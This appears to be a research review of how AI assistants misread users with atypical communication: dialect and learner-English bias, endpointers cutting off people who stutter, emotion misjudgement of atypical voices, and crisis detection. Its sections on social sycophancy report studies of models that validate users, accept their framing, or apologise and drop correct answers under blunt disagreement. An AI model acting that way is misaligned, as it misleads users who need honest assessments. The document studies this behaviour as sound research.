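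With questions in English, GPT-4 matched the majority 60% of the time for the United States and 64% for Mexico, but only 40% for India. No model did better than 41% for India. Indian answers differed most from those of the other countries, so a model that gives everyone the same typical answer would be wrong most often there. Naming the country sometimes helped a lot, raising GPT-4's accuracy on questions in Hindi by 21 percentage points.

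The test used GPT-4 and other models that are now old. It contained no user messages, so it measures knowledge of typical reactions rather than the ability to read a particular person. It also shows how trying to avoid misreading people can lead to stereotyping. An assistant that assumes an Indian user is untroubled by an arranged marriage matches the majority reaction but may be badly wrong about that user.

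### Failing to understand the words

Some failures come from not understanding the words rather than from misreading the person. Painter and colleagues imagine an Indian customer who asks someone to "kindly do the needful" and "prepone" a late delivery. An assistant misreads this customer if it takes "kindly do the needful" for impatience, but not if it simply doesn't know that "prepone" means to bring forward.

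*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measured only the first kind of failure. The researchers used software to rewrite multiple-choice questions in six varieties of English, including African American, Indian and Singaporean English, and compared three models' answers to the rewritten and standard versions. The questions are about facts, so the study could not test whether models misread a writer's mood.

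The largest drops were about 20 percentage points, but those figures cover only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. The score on these questions can only fall, and any rewording would turn some lucky guesses into errors. Without this restriction, the differences are much smaller. For example, GPT-4o-mini answered 71.5% of one set of exam questions correctly in standard English and 69.2% in African American English.

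A few grammatical features account for much of the drop. The three that Pan and colleagues examined most closely were "y'all", leaving out "is" or "are", and using "it" where standard English has "there". In the American dialects, each alone accounted for 64% to 85% of the drop on the questions where it applied. This is encouraging because developers could train models on a short list of features, although no such list exists for abruptness or sarcasm.

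Learners of English also get worse answers. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, turned Chinese users' requests for help with writing into English at different levels of fluency, then scored the replies of 34 open models from 1 to 5. Raising one aspect of a prompt's fluency by a point on a four-point scale raised the reply's score by 0.04 to 0.14 points, while using a model ten times larger raised it by about 0.21. The models rarely copied spelling mistakes, but they tended to mirror a prompt's weak organisation and limited vocabulary.

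Not all of this is unfair to learners. Content, which covers how well the writer develops their ideas, was one of the aspects with the largest effect, and even a reader who understood the writer perfectly would give a worse answer to a vaguer request. The scores also measure how useful the replies were, not what the models inferred about the person asking. However, poor answers and misreadings can make each other worse. A learner who gets a poor answer may repeat the request more bluntly, which gives the assistant a new cue to misinterpret.

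### Do newer models do better?

Better models clearly understand more dialect. Painter and colleagues assume that a modern model will understand their Indian, Australian and Northern English customers, and are concerned that it replies to all of them in standard American English. It is less clear that better models judge people more fairly. In the Japanese email study, the more capable models reproduced the human bias more closely, and the two small open models showed the weakest penalties. A weak model may seem fairer partly because it fails to notice what a native reader would.

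In Dorn and colleagues' results, whether a model counts as an improvement depends on the measure. GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate of the seven models they tested, but its false alarm rates for anger were the most unequal. Its overall false alarm rate for anger was 12%, compared with 37% for SpanEmo, so a speaker of African American English would be better off with GPT-4o-mini, even though SpanEmo looks slightly fairer by the ratio. Nobody seems to have repeated this test with the leading models of 2026, or to have asked the people who wrote such messages what they felt.

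Orita and colleagues note that learners also increasingly use AI to draft or revise their writing. This may remove some of the cues that lead to harsh judgements of their emails. It is less likely to help with their messages to the assistant itself, because few people would revise a request for writing help before sending it.

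## Do voice assistants misread people with atypical speech?

Voice assistants interrupt many people who stutter and misrecognize the words of people with severe speech impairments, so they can act on a request that the user didn't make or hadn't finished. There is much less evidence on whether they get these users' feelings wrong. An older emotion detector rated the voices of people with Parkinson's disease as sadder than other voices, but several recent voice models seem to ignore a user's tone unless it is extreme.

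The risk depends partly on how the assistant processes speech. In the older design, speech recognition software turns the audio into a transcript and a language model sees only the transcript, so wrong words can mislead the model but a sad-sounding voice can't. Newer voice-native models take in the audio itself, so they may also treat pitch, pace and pauses as cues to emotion. Both kinds of assistant have to detect when the user has finished speaking.

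### Pauses that look like the end of a turn

A component called an endpointer determines whether the user has finished speaking, partly from how long they have been silent. If it acts too early, the system misreads the user as ready for a reply while they are still trying to get a word out.

Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, tested Apple's endpointer, which detects when a speaker has finished, on voice commands from 41 people with moderate or severe stutters. It cut off an average of 23.8% of their commands at a setting that cut off 3% of commands from the general population. Seven of the 41 had more than half their commands cut off. The problem was worst for people who often had blocks, in which a speaker gets stuck and may make no sound at all.

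Waiting longer prevented most of these errors. Lea and colleagues used recordings from other people who stutter to choose three more patient settings.

| Endpointer tuned for | Commands cut off | Median wait after the user finishes |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 seconds |
| Mild stutters | 4.9% | 1.67 seconds |
| Moderate stutters | 2.5% | 2.19 seconds |
| Severe stutters | 0.8% | 3.10 seconds |

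Interruptions can cause more of the pauses that trigger them. One participant said of a smart speaker that cut in at the slightest pause, "It creates a sense of having to rush which makes my speech worse." But a three-second wait after every command would irritate many users. Holding down a button while speaking removes the need to guess when the user has finished, and all 27 participants whose devices offered this called it useful.

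Apple's system is now several years old, but the trade-off between replying quickly and not interrupting remains. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) found that, on Turkish speech, an endpointer that only timed silences had to wait 1.38 seconds after every turn to avoid interrupting more than 10% of the pauses within turns. A model that also used the words shortened the wait by only about a tenth of a second. In *TurnBench* (2026), endpointers that used sound alone were too quick to treat a turn as finished, while those that also used the words kept false alarms within the set limit. Words should help most when a sentence is plainly unfinished, such as "Set a timer for". They are less useful when someone trying to say "Call my sister's school" blocks after "Call my sister".

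Voice assistants can also interrupt people with dementia. *Everything Counts* (2025) describes research by Addlesee and Eshghi in which short mid-sentence pauses often prompted the assistant to respond, which frustrated users. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026), two participants with dementia had so much trouble saying the wake word, the phrase that makes a device start listening, that the researchers left them out of the accuracy results. Those results therefore look better than the whole group's experience.

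### Wrong words in the transcript

The usual measure of transcription accuracy is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + extra words + missing words) / words the speaker intended

Lea and colleagues give the example of someone who stutters at the start of "Add apples to my grocery list". If the system transcribes this as "had had balls to my grocery list", it has made three errors in a six-word sentence, an error rate of 50%. Good systems stay below 5% on typical speech.

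In September 2025, Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial systems on recordings of eight people with dysarthria, most of whom had cerebral palsy (*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, 2026). The table shows the range across those systems, alongside Lea and colleagues' results for 91 people who stutter. The two studies rated severity differently, so the columns are not directly comparable.

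| Severity | Dysarthria, eight systems | Stuttering, Apple's system |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.9–7.6% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | 17.7–31.6% | 13.6% |
| Severe | 51.8–68.8% | 49.2% |

Errors of this size can easily change what a user seems to feel. If someone mentions their medicine but the transcript mentions a celebration, they will appear to be in quite a different mood. The four language models that Alsayegh and Masood tested did no better on severe dysarthria than conventional speech recognition, although they might be expected to work out unclear words from context. GPT-4o sometimes switched to other languages, and instructing it to transcribe the English word for word lowered its error rate on severe dysarthria from 60.1% to 52.9%.

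Error rates also differed a lot between individuals. Averaged across the systems, the rate was 49% for one speaker with severe dysarthria and 78% for another. The mild and moderate groups had only two speakers each, so these figures don't reliably predict how well a system will understand a particular person.

An assistant can still work out what someone wants from a bad transcript. For people with severe stutters, Apple's system got about half the words wrong but misidentified the requested action in only 18% of commands. Most of the errors for people with moderate or severe stutters were extra words, often because the system transcribed repeated syllables as words. An assistant can still recognize a request for a timer with a few extra words in it. Errors probably matter more in open-ended conversation, where the assistant has no short list of likely commands to choose from. A language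 model that reads "I I I need need help" without hearing the stutter might also mistake the repetition for panic, although neither study tested this.

Voice-native models may avoid some of these problems. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) compared GPT-Realtime with a transcript-based system built on the same language model. When speakers corrected themselves partway through a request, GPT-Realtime scored 0.588 and the transcript-based system scored 0.176.

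### Can voice models hear frustration?

The best evidence on how current models interpret tone comes from Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*. They had a language model rewrite 353 tasks, such as maths problems and science questions, to sound frustrated without changing the task. A speech synthesiser then read the original and rewritten versions in both a neutral and a frustrated voice. This produced four clips per task, so they could separate the effect of the words from that of the voice. Eight voice-native models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered the tasks. Separately, the models were told to ignore the words and label each voice as neutral or frustrated.

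When the words were neutral, no model labelled more than 3.1% of the frustrated voices as frustrated. Yet seven of the eight recognised strong anger performed by actors in 73% to 100% of clips, so most can detect emotion in a voice. The models were told to ignore the words, but frustrated words still led them to report frustration in 40% to 75% of clips with a neutral voice. A frustrated voice made some models more likely to report frustration, but only when the words were frustrated too.

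Ten people listened to excerpts from 50 of the tasks with neutral wording. They heard frustration in 56% of the frustrated voices, but also in 25% of the neutral ones. If users were frustrated in 15% of their turns, a listener this accurate would be right only 28% of the time when they heard frustration. A model that matched these listeners would therefore miss less frustration but raise many more false alarms.

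Luo and colleagues also used a probe to look inside the two open models. Given a neutral and a frustrated reading of the same task, a probe on the part that processes sound picked out the frustrated one 67% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the time the models answered, accuracy had fallen to 61% and 54%. As in Kwon's experiment on what users wanted from feedback, the models contained information that they largely failed to use. A speaker's tone can apparently affect a model's answers even when the model doesn't report it. One commercial model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, almost never reported the frustration but got 7.7 percentage points more of the tasks right when the voice was frustrated.

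No one in these recordings was actually frustrated. The correct label was the emotion requested from a speech synthesiser, rather than a self-report or an observer's label. The frustration was so mild that a separate emotion detector classed 82% of the frustrated clips as neutral. A single program generated all the voices, which were typical English ones. But real speech can produce a similar pattern. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026), three emotion detectors recognised over 84% of neutral samples but missed most or all of the anger, fear and surprise. The study had only 65 samples.

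A model that ignores tone can't mistake a flat voice for sadness or a strained one for anger, which helps people with atypical speech. But it will miss the frustration of anyone whose words stay neutral, including the habitually polite user described earlier. This loss may be modest for most people. *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life* used short phone recordings to predict how people said they felt. Their words were a better guide than their tone, but the predictions correlated only weakly with people's own ratings (.37 for contentment and .24 for sadness).

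### Voices that sound sad or cold

Developers are starting to train models to pay more attention to tone, so it is important to know how these models would interpret an atypical voice. Human listeners often misjudge how people with atypical voices feel. Pitcairn, Clemie and colleagues (1990), in *Impressions of parkinsonian patients from their recorded voices*, played 16 listeners interviews with four people with Parkinson's disease and four with heart disease. The listeners found the people with Parkinson's cold, withdrawn and anxious, and thought they were enjoying the interview less. But the two groups did not differ on questionnaires about depression and mood. The study is small and old, but it comes closer to testing misreading than most newer work because it includes the speakers' own answers.

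In a later experiment, described in McGill University's *Parkinson’s disease research uncovers social barrier*, listeners who didn't know about the diagnosis similarly heard speakers with Parkinson's as less interested, less happy and less friendly than other older people. Knowing the person may not prevent such mistakes, since *Reformulating Psychological Difficulties in People with Parkinson's Disease* cites research in which carers often misjudged how the person they looked after was feeling.

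An atypical voice can also hide an emotion the speaker is trying to express, so an angry person may seem calm. According to *The Dysarthric Expressed Emotional Database (DEED)*, listeners in one study struggled to recognise most emotions in the speech of English speakers with dysarthria from Parkinson's, although a Dutch study found no significant difference from typical speakers.

Sechidis, Fusaroli and colleagues (2021), in *A machine learning perspective on the emotional content of Parkinsonian speech*, tested whether a model classifies emotion in the speech of people with Parkinson's as human listeners do. They trained the model on public collections of emotional speech to tell happiness from sadness, then ran it on speech from people with Parkinson's and a matched healthy group. The model consistently rated the speech of people with Parkinson's as more negative, and the more impaired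 a person's speech was, the more likely the model was to classify it as sad.

Sechidis and colleagues measured how sad the voices sounded rather than how sad the speakers were. Depression is common in Parkinson's, so some of the judgements may have been right. The link with speech impairment suggests that the model's judgements depended at least partly on the voice itself, but people with more severe symptoms may also have had more reason to be sad. The model also had only two emotion labels, so it had to assign one of them even to a quiet, flat voice.

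Training data could produce this error. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *CO-VADA* that if most of the happy recordings in a collection come from women, a model may learn to associate feminine voices with happiness. It could likewise learn to associate slow, flat voices with sadness, or terseness with annoyance. Their remedy adds copies of recordings converted into other speakers' voices. They tested it for differences by gender, race and age, but not for atypical speech.

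The labels can be biased too. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, list the subjectivity of emotion labels among the sources of bias in speech technology. They also set out a condition that labels should meet:

P(L | C, G = g) = P(L | C, G = g′)

L is the label, C is what the label is supposed to capture, such as the speaker's real emotion, and g and g′ are any two groups. The condition is that people in the same emotional state should be equally likely to get a given label, whichever group they belong to. If listeners label calm people with Parkinson's as sad more often than they label calm people without it as sad, the labels fail this condition.

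The direction of the error is harder to predict for autistic speakers. *Classification of Autistic and Non-Autistic Children's Speech* (2026) notes that autistic people's pitch can be unusually varied or unusually flat, so a model might classify one autistic person as excited and another as bored when both feel the same. For stuttering, *Social and Cognitive Impressions of Adults Who Do and Do Not Stutter* describes an experiment in which listeners inferred lower self-esteem from recordings of disordered speech. An actor imitated the disorders, so the experiment can't show whether listeners would be right about people who stutter.

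### Speaking through a device

These results come from people using their own voices, but they suggest likely problems for people who speak through a device. Someone who selects ten words a minute needs two minutes to write a 20-word message, so they may well send three words instead, and an assistant could mistake their brevity for annoyance, as with the habitually terse user. If the user composes a message in pieces and has the device read each one aloud, even the endpointer that waited longest in Lea and colleagues' study would probably cut in between them.

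The tone of a device's voice usually depends more on the software than on the user's mood, so models should ignore it. Luo and colleagues' results are mildly reassuring because their clips were also synthetic, and the models labelled at most 2.5% of the neutral ones as frustrated. But those clips were full spoken tasks averaging about 43 seconds, and a three-word message gives a model far less information.

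An assistant that ignores tone also has only the words as evidence of how a device user feels, and someone who has to work for every word may well leave their feelings out. If the assistant is unsure, it could ask a yes-or-no question, which the user might be able to answer with a single selection, whereas correcting a wrong guess about their mood could take them several minutes.

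## How does a wrong picture of the user lead to sycophancy?

Someone who asks an assistant "Did I do something wrong?" may want comfort or may want an answer. If the assistant wrongly assumes that they want comfort, it may reassure them instead of telling them what went wrong. Models often assume that people with personal problems are looking for validation, and there is some evidence that this makes their replies more sycophantic. This plausibly happens more often to people with atypical communication, but the evidence is indirect.

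### Three forms of social sycophancy

Social sycophancy means affirming a user's feelings, actions or framing when an honest assessment would not. *ELEPHANT* (2025), the benchmark behind much of this research, describes it as excessive protection of the user's "face", the image people want others to have of them.

The benchmark's three main measures are validation, indirectness and framing. In one test message, a user parks in supermarket spaces reserved for groups such as pregnant women, considers the spaces a publicity stunt, and asks whether parking there is really so bad. A reply shows validation if it calls the user's annoyance understandable, indirectness if it suggests that they "might consider" parking elsewhere instead of telling them to, and framing if it accepts their view that the spaces are a publicity stunt.

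A high score on the validation measure doesn't always mean flattery. *FIGS* (2026), which introduces a rival test, objects that the measure counts any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even at the start of a correct and independent reply. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) offers a stricter definition with three conditions: the user gives a cue that invites agreement, the reply moves towards it, and this compromises honesty or independent judgement. By that standard, "I'm sorry, that sounds hard" is ordinary kindness if a straight answer follows. The distinction matters for the experiments below because their clearest results concern validation.

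### Asking models what they assume

Cheng and colleagues suspected that models are socially sycophantic because they misjudge what users want. To find out what models assume, they asked each model to list its three most likely "mental models" of the user, with a probability for each, before replying to a message. For the message about parking, GPT-4o gave a 50% probability that the user was annoyed at exclusive rules, 30% that they wanted justification, and 20% that they were rebelling against social norms.

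They did this for 500 messages from each of six collections. In the three collections about social problems, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase, appearing in 12% to 16% of responses. The phrase appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's responses and 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's on one of these collections, a set of Reddit posts in which the writer was in the wrong. In a collection of everyday ChatGPT conversations, the models' assumptions were mostly about creative writing, and only 2% contained the word "validation".

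Free text is hard to compare, so Cheng and colleagues also had the models score nine assumptions about each user from 0 to 1. They predicted that six would increase sycophancy: that the user is right, that the user knows more about the situation than the model, and that the user seeks emotional support, companionship, belonging or validation. They expected the other three to reduce it: that the user seeks information, practical help or an objective view.

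The more a model assumed that a user needed emotional support, the more validating its reply was, with an average correlation of .62. The more it assumed that the user was right, the more its reply accepted the user's framing (.47). However, asking models to score these assumptions sometimes made their replies more sycophantic than usual, so models may behave differently when they have just stated their assumptions.

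A correlation also can't show that the assumption causes the reply. Most readers of a distressed message would both infer that the writer needs support and answer warmly, even if neither caused the other. The correlation doesn't show that the assumptions were wrong, either. Human annotators judged how well the models' guesses fitted the messages, but the writers never said what they had wanted.

### Changing the assumption inside the model

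To test causation, Cheng and colleagues intervened on the activations of two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. They started with linear probes like those described earlier, but trained them to predict an assumption score instead of the user's age or gender:

ŷ = v · h + b

Here h is the model's activations averaged over the user's message, v is the probe's weights, b is a constant, and ŷ is the predicted score. The score could be for how much the user wants emotional support, for example.

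The weights also indicate a direction. Adding a multiple of v to the activations moves them towards those that the model has when it scores a user highly on that assumption. While the model wrote its reply, Cheng and colleagues therefore replaced h with:

h + αv

A positive α strengthens the assumption, a negative α weakens it, and an α of 0 leaves it unchanged. The researchers tested values from −4 to 4 and rated the replies from 1 to 5 for each form of sycophancy. The results mostly matched their predictions, except for objectivity.

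| Form of sycophancy | Strengthening the six assumptions predicted to increase it | Strengthening the assumption that the user wants information or practical help |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Rose | Fell |
| Indirectness | Rose | No clear change |
| Framing | No clear change | Fell slightly |

Contrary to prediction, models became more indirect when steered towards assuming that the user wanted an objective view. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a less objective reply is more opinionated and therefore more direct. If so, telling an assistant to be objective might produce more hedging when the user wants a plain verdict.

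Steering the model's assumptions about the user did little harm to the general quality of its replies, as rated by another model. When Cheng and colleagues steered directly against sycophancy, quality fell by as much as half. They take this as a sign that a message leads the model to make assumptions about the user, and that these assumptions lead to the sycophantic reply.

They caution that steering does not prove that the model contains a distinct assumption about the user, since some unidentified factor could influence both the probe's score and the reply. The direction v might also capture language features that tend to accompany the assumption, such as emotional wording. One of their checks gives some reason for this caution. If steering changed the assumption, the steered model should describe the user differently when asked. It did so in the expected way for 17 of the 27 probes on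 the larger model and only 15 of the 36 on the smaller one.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Many of the reported correlations between steering strength and sycophancy are close to 1, but this only means that each increase in strength moved the average rating in the same direction, perhaps by very little. Steering towards "validation-seeking", a common assumption, had no consistent effect on indirectness or framing. The best-supported conclusion is that changing the activations linked to these assumptions changes how comforting a reply is. The evidence that it makes a model go along with a user's mistaken premise is weaker.

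### Why models might expect people to want reassurance

Cheng and colleagues suggest that models learned what such messages mean from conversations between people, but users want something different from an AI than from other people. They call this difference an expectation gap.

To measure it, the study used 50 Reddit posts asking who was in the wrong and 48 pairs of messages written by GPT-4o. One message in each pair seeks reassurance ("This headache is probably nothing, right?"), and the other asks for information, such as which symptoms separate a harmless headache from a worrying one. Participants chose between information, esteem support (such as reassurance) and emotional support (such as comfort). The table shows how often participants chose esteem or emotional support.

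| Messages | Human reader | AI reader |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing for reassurance | 94% | 58% |
| Reddit posts | 68% | 54% |

An assistant that always comforted people who fished for reassurance would therefore give 42% of them something other than what they mainly expected. It would still be right for most of them, so the models' assumption is a reasonable first guess, but it becomes a problem when the models treat it as certain.

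The comparison has a weakness, because the two groups answered different questions. Participants considering a human reader said what the asker was seeking, while those considering an AI imagined asking the question themselves and said what support they would expect. Someone can want comfort without expecting it from an AI. In a further experiment, annotators read text described as either "a message" or "a user message to an AI" and inferred what the writer wanted. They again thought that people writing to an AI wanted more information and practical help. A difference between the questions can't explain this result, but the annotators were still guessing what other people wanted.

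The problem may also come from the human preference datasets that developers use to train assistants, not just from human conversation. *ELEPHANT* found that these datasets implicitly reward socially sycophantic replies, so a model could learn that comforting users earns good ratings, whatever it assumes about them.

### When the same assumption leads to a different reply

Kumar and colleagues also repeated part of this work. They had retrained copies of Qwen3-32B on descriptions of AI users, which changed the motives the model inferred from ordinary requests. They gave the original model and the retrained copies 300 requests for advice and asked for three mental models of each user.

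The original model described users as seeking validation or reassurance for 27% of the requests. The rate fell to 10% in the copy trained on documents about helpful users, 12% in the copies trained on ambitious or task-focused users, and 17% in the copy trained on exploitative users. Training on descriptions of AI users therefore seems to change how often a model makes this assumption. But the rate fell in all four copies, including the one trained on unflattering descriptions, so part of the drop may come from the extra training itself rather than the documents' content.

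When scoring users from 0 to 1, the copy trained on text about exploitative users leaned more than the others towards assuming that users wanted validation rather than objectivity. Yet its replies were the least sycophantic on all three measures. The correlation between these assumptions and validating replies was only .31 in the original model and effectively zero (−.02) in this copy. Its descriptions of users mentioned manipulation, deception or similar motives for 36% of the requests, compared with at most 8% for the other models. Perhaps it assumed that users wanted validation but was not inclined to provide it.

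A wrong assumption about the user does not always produce sycophancy. A model that wrongly infers that a user wants reassurance may provide it, ignore the supposed wish, or respond with suspicion, which is little better for a user who only asked a question.

A model with an accurate picture of the user can still be sycophantic. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), models echoed users' perspectives more when earlier conversations had given them some understanding of the user. But their tendency to avoid telling users they were wrong was not significantly related to how well they understood the user. Correcting a model's picture of someone may therefore stop it from comforting a person who wanted facts, but it might also give the model a more precise idea of what that person would like to hear.

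### How an unusual style could make this worse

Atypical communication can cause sycophancy in this way only if the user's style leads the model to a wrong assumption about what they want, and that assumption changes the reply. The first step is mostly conjecture, but Cheng and colleagues' steering results support the second, at least for comforting replies in two older models.

Suppose an autistic user asks, "Was my email rude?" because they want to know how it came across and write the next one differently. Many people who ask this are worried and hope to hear "no". A model that assumes this user wants the same reassurance may say that the email was fine and that their concern shows how considerate they are. If the email was rude, the user doesn't find out and may send another like it. This is most harmful to people who find such things hard to judge alone. The autistic ChatGPT users in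 Ma and colleagues' study warned each other that it agreed too readily, though nothing shows that it agreed with them more than with anyone else.

A second-language writer might add "I am sorry, my English is very bad" to a request for corrections because modesty is polite in their first language. A model could take the apology as a sign of insecurity and praise the text instead of correcting it.

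There is some evidence that wording like this matters. In Cheng and colleagues' pairs, models gave the messages that sought reassurance an average validation-seeking score of .83, compared with .34 for the versions that asked for information. But the pairs differ in content as well as style. One message asks whether a CV looks okay and adds that the writer is embarrassed by it, while its partner asks for a review of the CV's impact and clarity. Giving both the same score would mean ignoring what the first writer said about their feelings.

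These scores also suggest that some atypical styles could protect against sycophancy. An autistic user who asks for a list of everything that could seem rude in an email has written something much like the information-seeking versions, and may get a franker answer than most people do. If this user is upset and would also like some kindness, the model is more likely to miss that than to be sycophantic. The hypothesis therefore predicts more sycophancy only for people whose ordinary wording resembles the majority's way of asking for reassurance.

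### Does blunt disagreement make models give in?

In a second version of the hypothesis, a model that mistakes a blunt "That's wrong" for anger might abandon a correct answer to calm the user down.

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues studied how 14 models respond to disagreement (*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, 2026). The researchers worded the same criticism at three strengths, from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false", without personal insults. The models explicitly apologized in 22.5% of replies to the mildest wording and 42.4% of replies to the strongest. A habitually blunt user would therefore get more apologies than someone who made the same point gently.

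However, a model can apologize without giving in. Across all three strengths, 59% of the apologetic replies kept the original claim, compared with 68% of the other replies. Models dropped or replaced their claim in about 17% of all replies, but the rate was 0.8% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for a much smaller and older DeepSeek model.

Alnasser and colleagues warn that users may take an apology as a sign that the model has corrected itself. Someone who reads "You're absolutely right, I apologise" literally would have particular reason to think so, and might not notice that the answer had not changed.

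Two other results count against the idea that models give in because they detect anger. In Cheng and colleagues' study, steering the models' assumptions had only weak and inconsistent effects on whether they accepted users' false factual claims. The voice models in Luo and colleagues' study often detected frustrated wording, but that wording changed their accuracy by less than four percentage points. However, those users had not contradicted an answer, and the tasks had right answers. Giving in may be more of a risk with advice, where there is no fixed answer.

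### What changes when only the wording changes

A direct test would keep the content of a message fixed, vary its style, and measure both what the model assumes about the user and how it replies. The closest studies used scripted messages rather than the writing of autistic people, second-language writers or dialect speakers, and they scored the replies without measuring what the models assumed.

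Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, such as what to call a cat, and changed one word in the user's message. The models agreed about 27 percentage points more often when the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" than when they wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?". The difference went the same way in 103 of the 106 models. Part of this gap may come from the literal meaning, since a model can accept that Luna might be better without thinking that it is. In a version that reduced this problem ("I should go with Luna, maybe?"), the gap was still about 21 points.

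A model may agree more often with someone who says "maybe" out of habit or politeness than with someone who is equally sure but doesn't hedge. The questions had no right answers, though, so the extra agreement wasn't necessarily harmful.

Other changes in form have had mixed effects. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which models were substantially more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions. That could put people who state their views plainly at a disadvantage. By contrast, in *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) rewrote 300 requests for relationship advice as statements, conditionals, questions and commands, and concluded that grammatical form alone made no systematic difference. Whether the user implied that they were in the right mattered more.

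In their figures, both models validated the user less often when the wording was more direct, which bears on users who communicate that way. According to human raters, GPT-5 Mini validated the user in 64% of its first replies to statements and 46% of those to commands. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 63% and 49%. The statements often expressed doubt, as in "I don't know if I should stop feeling this way", while the commands used "Tell me if" instead of "I don't know if". The lower rates may therefore reflect the missing doubt rather than the grammar.

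It is unclear whether any of these effects depend on what a model assumes about the user. Parikh argues that the reaction to "right?" does not depend on such an assumption. Many recent models agreed less when the user added "right?" than when they asked a neutral question. But the same models agreed at least as often as usual when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", which reveals the same preference. If the models had inferred that the user wanted validation and resisted giving it, they should have agreed less in both cases.

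Parikh also tested successive versions of four open model families. None showed the gap between "maybe?" and "right?" after initial training on text, but all did after the further training that turns a model into an assistant. At least for this cue, the gap seems to come from how developers train assistants rather than from human conversation. If models are responding to certain phrases rather than to a picture of the user, correcting that picture would not be enough. Developers would have to train them to give the same answer however the user phrases the question.

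## Does crisis detection fail people who express distress differently?

Crisis detection systems automatically recognize suicide risk, self-harm or acute distress in a conversation. A missed crisis can leave someone without help, and a false alarm can now lead a company to contact the user's friend. No one seems to have measured whether the systems in use make more of these errors with autistic people, second-language writers or dialect speakers. But there is evidence that models do worse when people express suicidal thoughts indirectly, and that one well-known sign of depression in writing isn't reliable for everyone.

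### What deployed systems do

OpenAI seems to have published the most about its system. Its first example for safety routing was a conversation with signs of acute distress, but by the end of September 2025 the trigger was wider. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, that the system may switch models when a conversation touches on "sensitive and emotional topics". It switches one message at a time, and ChatGPT names the active model if the user asks. A user who complains about a bad day at work is discussing an emotional topic without being in a crisis, so switching models for that user isn't necessarily an error.

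OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The estimate is based on what people wrote, not on whether ChatGPT harmed them, and it leaves out anyone who only hinted. By February 2026, more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share stayed the same, about 1.35 million people had such conversations each week.

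OpenAI also had psychiatrists and psychologists compare replies from the updated GPT-5 and GPT-4o. In difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, they found that the updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers. The experts agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so even professionals often differed over what a good reply was. The updated GPT-5 scored 91% on an automated test, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5.

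These results are about replies and don't show how often the system recognises who is at risk. The same is true of the scores in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which rose from .874 to .933 for conversations about self-harm intent. That test checks only that a reply contains nothing OpenAI's policy forbids, so a harmless reply could pass even if the system missed the user's distress.

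Since May 2026, adults have been able to name a friend or relative for ChatGPT to alert. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), if automated systems detect talk of self-harm that seems seriously worrying, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then look at the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message with no details of the chat. OpenAI concedes that an alert "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing".

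Human review should remove some false alarms, but it can't identify people the automated system never flagged. If the reviewers read unusual messages the way most strangers do, they will also fail to remove some false alarms.

The same month, OpenAI described training ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation or in previous ones. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the signs were spread over several conversations. Without the starting rates, it is hard to tell how many failures remain. Context could help people whose single messages are difficult to read. But the notes that carry it between conversations scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. A misreading in one conversation could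 therefore affect the next.

Other developers publish less. Anthropic's help page describes the classifier and helpline banner mentioned earlier. In Axios' *Study* (2026), Google says only that its approach draws on research and that Gemini continues to improve. None of the three companies seems to publish how often its detection misses people in crisis or raises false alarms, let alone separate rates for disabled users or speakers of different dialects.

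### Hints and practical requests

A direct statement such as "I want to die" is much easier to detect than a hint. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test for AI systems that support caregivers, included both. On average, four models detected 36.9% of the explicit signals and 13.8% of the masked ones, such as a mention of "stockpiling pills". Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the four, detected 58.3% and 31.2%, respectively. The scores were provisional and assigned by a language model, and there were only 17 scenarios.

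Leading models seem unlikely to miss most explicit statements of crisis. In *CRADLE BENCH* (Byun, Lipschutz et al., 2025), mental health professionals labelled 600 Reddit posts for seven kinds of crisis, including suicidal thoughts, self-harm and domestic violence. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro all reached an F1 of about .84 or .85. But the professionals gave a post a crisis label only if it contained clear indicators. If someone's distress was real but hard to recognise, the test may have counted "no crisis" as the correct answer and penalised a model that recognised the distress.

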